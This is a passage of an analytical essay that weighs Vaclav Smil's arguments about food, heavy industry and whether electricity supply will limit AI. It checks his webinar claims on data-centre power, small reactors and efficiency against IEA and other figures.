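Economists often use Hulten's theorem to estimate the damage from trouble in one industry, multiplying the fall in its productivity by its sales as a share of the economy. Applied to the loss of both harvests, this would give a loss of about half a per cent of world output, which is far too low. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, accounted for large losses of things people can't easily replace, which almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. Spending on oil rose from about 2 per cent of world output in 1970 to about 7.5 per cent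 around 1980, according to NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, because people had to keep buying it.

Smil's own correction to the economic statistics is less convincing. He adds processing, transport, shops and kitchens to farming and, by Anghelescu's account, concludes that food makes up 25 to 30 per cent of global economic activity. But that figure is still a measure of size and, like the price of wheat, doesn't measure how bad a famine would be.

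A third quantity is the effect of having a bit more of something or improving it. People make choices of that kind, not between having grain and having phones, and adding to the more indispensable thing isn't always the better choice. One per cent more wheat might do little in a world that wastes so much food. Phones, meanwhile, let Kenyans without bank accounts send and save money, and Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that this had lifted 194,000 households out of poverty. The value of AI likewise depends on what it changes, which can't be determined by comparing how much people depend on food and electronics overall.

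### AI in the fields and factories

AI might change how we make food and materials. Smil's Time article ends by denying that "artificial intelligence designs", apps or dematerialisation will change our dependence on fossil fuels for these materials. But he says this dependence will last until all the energy for making them comes from renewable sources. AI could conceivably help speed up that change.

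Smil has already accepted a small version of this. The book describes two direct ways to stop nitrogen escaping from fields and calls precision farming the more practical one. Farmers analyse the soil and apply fertiliser only where crops need it, using information in place of some of the ammonia. Anghelescu estimates that raising the share of nitrogen that reaches the crop from 40 per cent to between 60 and 65 would cut the need for synthetic nitrogen by about a third. The equipment exists, but fertiliser is so cheap that farmers have little reason to be careful with it. Better AI wouldn't change that unless it made saving fertiliser almost free.

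Smil's strongest reply is that these industries are so large that they take decades to change. BASF ran thousands of experiments to find a cheap catalyst for making ammonia, and AI might well shorten a search like that, but the search was a small part of the job. The first plant opened in 1913, and by Delwel's timeline world production had reached only 30 million tonnes by 1970, after growing eightfold in twenty years. Steel would be slower to replace, because blast furnaces make almost 1.3 billion tonnes of iron a year and a new process would need some 650 plants producing two million tonnes each. In 2022 Smil cited a forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would supply 2 per cent of the world's energy by 2030. That now looks far too high, as the International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that low-emission hydrogen was still less than 1 per cent of all hydrogen production.

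His own figures also show how fast heavy industry can grow when someone is determined to build it. China ordered thirteen large ammonia and urea plants from an American company in 1972, little more than a decade after the deadliest famine in history, and ended food rationing in 1984. In 2018 and 2019 it made nearly as much cement as the United States had in the whole twentieth century. But China was adding capacity it lacked, whereas replacing fossil fuels in steel or cement means closing plants that still work. Their owners will resist unless the new process is much cheaper or a government forces them to switch. An AI system that found a much cheaper process would therefore speed up the replacement, but someone would still have to build the 650 plants.

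## Whether electricity supply limits AI

AI depends on heavy industry, because data centres need power stations, cables and cooling. Smil applied his argument about energy to AI when Frances Sellers interviewed him in a webinar for Fundación Bankinter, the foundation of a Spanish bank. The interview is his fullest recent statement on AI. The write-up is undated, but Manzano (2026) forwarded an invitation headed *Webinar Vaclav Smil* to a mailing list on 21 January 2026, so the webinar probably took place in late January or soon after.

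Fundación Bankinter had announced that Smil would speak in English, but its write-up paraphrases him and seems to be translated from Spanish, since it calls nuclear fusion "the merger" at one point. The positions below are therefore the foundation's account of Smil's views, not his own words.

### Fifty gigawatts by 2030

The United States will need about 50 gigawatts (GW) of new electrical capacity for data centres by 2030, and the world about 100, according to figures that Fundación Bankinter credits to "the most cited scenarios". A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the steady electricity use of a city of a million people in a rich country. Smil was presumably repeating other people's forecasts. He also warned that forecasts about AI become highly speculative within five years.

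Smil was just as concerned about where data centres would go. Companies build them near large cities, or wherever they can get land and power, so a few regions take most of the load, and the American East Coast already has a large share. He pointed out that the United States has no truly national grid and builds power stations and lines slowly, while China has built them fast for twenty years.

The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) has more recent figures. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, and the agency expects them to use about 950 in 2030. One gigawatt running for a thousand hours supplies one terawatt-hour, so the increase of 465 terawatt-hours, spread over a year, is an average of 53 GW. That looks like only about half of Smil's 100 GW.

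The two forecasts agree quite well, because his figure is for capacity and the agency's is for consumption. The IEA also expects data-centre capacity to grow by more than 100 GW by 2030, and operators install much more capacity than they use. The Electric Power Research Institute found that the largest data centres it examined drew 75 per cent of their grid-connected capacity on average, and smaller shared ones 57 per cent. At those rates, 50 GW of new capacity would use as much electricity as thirty or forty cities, rather than the fifty given in the write-up.

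### Why he sees no quick fix

Smil objects that data centres run day and night, and that nobody has built enough storage to cover the gaps in wind and solar power. This rules out running them on wind and solar alone, but a data centre on the grid can also draw on other sources. The IEA expects renewables to supply more than a third of data centres' electricity in 2030. It also calculates that companies could match up to 80 per cent of their demand hour by hour with wind, solar and batteries without paying much more than they do for ordinary renewable contracts, though matching the last fifth would be expensive. Smil is right that fossil fuel use will grow too, as the agency expects gas-fired generation for data centres to more than double.

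Smil considers gas turbines the most immediate option, because manufacturers already make them in many sizes and builders can install them in months. He doubted that there was enough gas for such fast growth, although he said later in the same webinar that oil and gas were plentiful and anyone with money could buy them. Turbines are in shorter supply than gas, and buyers now wait about five years for one. That wait supports his doubt about fast growth better than a gas shortage does.

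Some American developers hope to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas plants on site. Companies have plans for more than 100 GW of these plants worldwide. In February 2026 the IEA checked satellite images of 50 GW of on-site power projects and found that construction had not started on three-quarters of the capacity. The agency expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030. Turbines are out of service 5 to 15 per cent of the time, so a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of them to be as reliable as the grid. After allowing for these spare turbines, on-site plants would cover only 6 to 13 per cent of the growth in American data-centre capacity.

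Smil would not bet on fusion. In the 2022 experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the fuel released more energy than the lasers delivered to it, but only about a hundredth of what the lasers had drawn from the grid. He expects ITER, the international fusion project, to reach full operation between 2035 and 2040, and commercial power to come no earlier than 2045. Even if commercial fusion arrives ten years sooner than he expects, it will be too late for the data centres of 2030.

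Smil dismissed data centres in space as another promise, like those about Mars and the Hyperloop, from people with a poor record. He could have made a better case with numbers. Sunlight in orbit carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so at 25 per cent efficiency a 1 GW data centre would need about three square kilometres of solar panels, plus large radiators to get rid of the heat.

### How many small reactors

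Smil was most forceful about small modular reactors (SMRs). He told Pictet in 2023 that he first heard about them in 1982 from Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and that if one had been built for every mention since then, the world would have more power than it could use. In the webinar he said no SMR was operating commercially in the West. He accepts that reactors work, since France gets most of its electricity from them, but he questions how many reactors companies can build by 2030.

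The write-up assumes 50 megawatts per reactor and concludes that 50 GW would take "thousands" of them. But 50 GW is 50,000 megawatts, which makes 1,000 reactors. Only the worldwide figure of 100 GW would take 2,000. Many of the proposed designs are also larger than 50 megawatts, and the number falls in proportion:

| Size of each reactor | Reactors for 50 GW | Reactors for 100 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 50 megawatts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
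| 100 megawatts | 500 | 1,000 |
| 300 megawatts | 167 | 334 |
| 1,000 megawatts (a large conventional reactor) | 50 | 100 |

Building reactors in large numbers isn't impossible in itself. Airbus and Boeing together deliver more than a thousand airliners a year, but they have had decades of practice and don't need local residents to accept their product. Companies often build data centres beside housing, and Smil asked who would want a reactor next door.

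Even with 167 reactors, Smil is almost certainly right about 2030. Agreements to supply data centres from SMRs grew from about 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW a year later, but the IEA expects the first of these reactors to start only around 2030. Reopening old reactors is quicker but adds little, as Smil said. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a Three Mile Island reactor, which its owner plans to restart in 2027. The reactor would supply 835 MW, less than 2 per cent of 50 GW.

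### AI's electricity and steel's coal

Smil often compares a large number with a larger one. If 50 GW of data centres ran at full power all year, they would use 438 terawatt-hours (50 GW × 8,760 hours), or about 1.6 exajoules. That is less than a twentieth of the 34 exajoules used to make steel.

This comparison understates AI's energy use when the electricity comes from fuel, because generating a joule of electricity takes more than a joule of fuel. A gas turbine turns roughly 40 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so generating 1.6 exajoules would burn about 4 exajoules of gas, nearly an eighth of the energy used to make steel. Wind and solar power burn no fuel, so no single conversion is right for every data centre. By any of these measures, the new American data centres would use far less energy than the world's steelworks.

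Data centres used only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, but they can still overwhelm a local grid. The IEA puts their share at 20 to 30 per cent in some of the places where they cluster. A steelworks can stockpile coal from another continent, but power stations have to generate electricity as people use it, and wires have to carry it to the site. Companies can build a data centre in one or two years, while a grid connection takes five to ten years in many places. The computers that train AI also work in step, so their demand can jump suddenly. One group of these computers went from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, which a gas turbine can't follow without batteries or similar equipment.

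The queues for grid connections look even more alarming, but they may overstate future demand. Developers may apply in several places for one project, and grid operators can't tell which projects will ever need the power. In Texas, large users had requested 63 GW by December 2024 and more than 230 GW by January 2026, compared with the state's record demand of 85 GW. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

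### Real demand, hype and worthwhile uses

Smil said in the webinar that part of the demand is real and a significant part is hype. He compared AI to personal computers and the internet, which also came with promises of total transformation. He expects electronics to become more efficient by an amount nobody can predict, and advised against extrapolating linearly from today's figures. This position is more careful than his answer to Barnard in 2018, when he called AI one of many hypes.

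In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025), the energy analyst Amory Lovins also argues that AI's future demand is highly uncertain and that companies could waste hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and power supplies. He recalls a 1999 forecast by the American coal industry, quoted in McKibben's *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Data centres used 4.4 per cent in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. McKibben was very angry with Smil about climate but largely agrees with him here.

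The coal industry was wrong about how much electricity the internet would use, but the internet still changed a great deal. A forecast of AI's power demand could be wrong in the same way even if AI doesn't disappoint. At least some of the demand has already arrived. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, the year Lovins wrote.

Asked which uses of AI deserve the energy, Smil put health and long-term care first, including diagnosis, hospital management and clinical trials. This is consistent with his mockery of IBM's Watson, which was aimed at the claim that AI would replace doctors, not at AI that helps them. He put improving the food system second, especially by cutting waste. He thinks trivial uses should not compete for scarce energy.

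Food waste ranks so high because, by Smil's figures, about 12 per cent of the world's energy goes into food that nobody eats. He said that producing, moving, chilling and cooking food takes about 30 per cent of the world's energy and that people waste about 40 per cent of the food. Data centres use less than 1 per cent of the world's energy, even counting the fuel burned to make their electricity, so if AI cut food waste by a tenth, it would save more energy than all data centres now use. However, Smil blames the waste on cheap food, which software can't do much about. European families threw away almost nothing when food took half their income, and it now takes 10 to 15 per cent.

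The IEA estimates more broadly that existing AI tools would save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035 if everyone who could use them in industry, transport and buildings did so. It forecasts that all data centres will use about 3.4 exajoules of electricity in 2030. But many of the tools are small, specialised programs. They need far less computing power than the large general models behind most of the growth in demand, so a country could get most of the savings without most of the data centres.

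Restricting trivial uses of AI would be hard and might save very little electricity. Answering every internet search in the world with a simple AI text reply would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use. Generating video, or running agents that work through long tasks by themselves, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. Some of those agents do medical research and others write advertisements, and their electricity use doesn't show which they are doing.

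### Stopping AI, slowing it or raising its price

Electricity is unlikely to stop AI companies, because they can afford to pay a lot for it. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including the computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. The middle of that range, spread over six years, is $7,500 a year. Supplying a kilowatt of power all year costs about $530 at the cheapest American industrial prices and about $1,750 from on-site gas turbines that are often out of service. More than tripling the price of power raises the total annual cost by only about 15 per cent.

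Other customers can't afford such increases as easily. In the region that includes Virginia's data centres, the price that power stations receive for being available has reached the legal maximum in successive auctions, and the market's independent monitor named expected data-centre demand as a key reason. AI's demand could hurt a steelworks or a household on the same grid well before it hurt an AI company.

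Waiting for electricity is a bigger problem for AI companies than its price, because chips lose value while a building has no power. The evidence supports Smil here. The IEA kept its forecast for 2030 close to last year's, despite a surge in investment, because shortages make faster growth less likely. Specialised memory is also scarce. Analysts estimate that factories can make enough for about 25 GW of AI servers a year until 2027, so more power stations alone wouldn't speed up growth much before then.

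Smil's list of fixes, as the foundation reports it, omits a promising one, which is for data centres to draw less power from the grid when demand peaks. Utilities build grids for those few hours, and much of the equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. The IEA calculates that if data centres could cut their demand for between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the hours in a year (roughly 9 to 88 hours), today's electricity systems would have room for all the new ones it expects until 2035. They could do this by using batteries or on-site generators, or by postponing work. Operators dislike leaving expensive chips idle, and many have contracts that penalise interruptions, but changing a contract is quicker than building a reactor. The idea also fits Smil's final message to the webinar, which was to use less.

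The improvement in efficiency that Smil declined to predict has been very large. The research group Epoch AI estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Costs can fall without energy use falling, because chips also get cheaper, but the IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Better software is part of the reason. Research the IEA cites found that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance has halved about every eight months.

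Total consumption rose anyway, because more people used AI and gave it harder tasks. But even if the electricity supply stopped growing, AI could still do more each year with the same power for as long as those gains continued. A shortage would probably make video and agents more expensive and lengthen waits for new data centres. Only a very severe shortage would make it hard to get a chatbot to answer a question.
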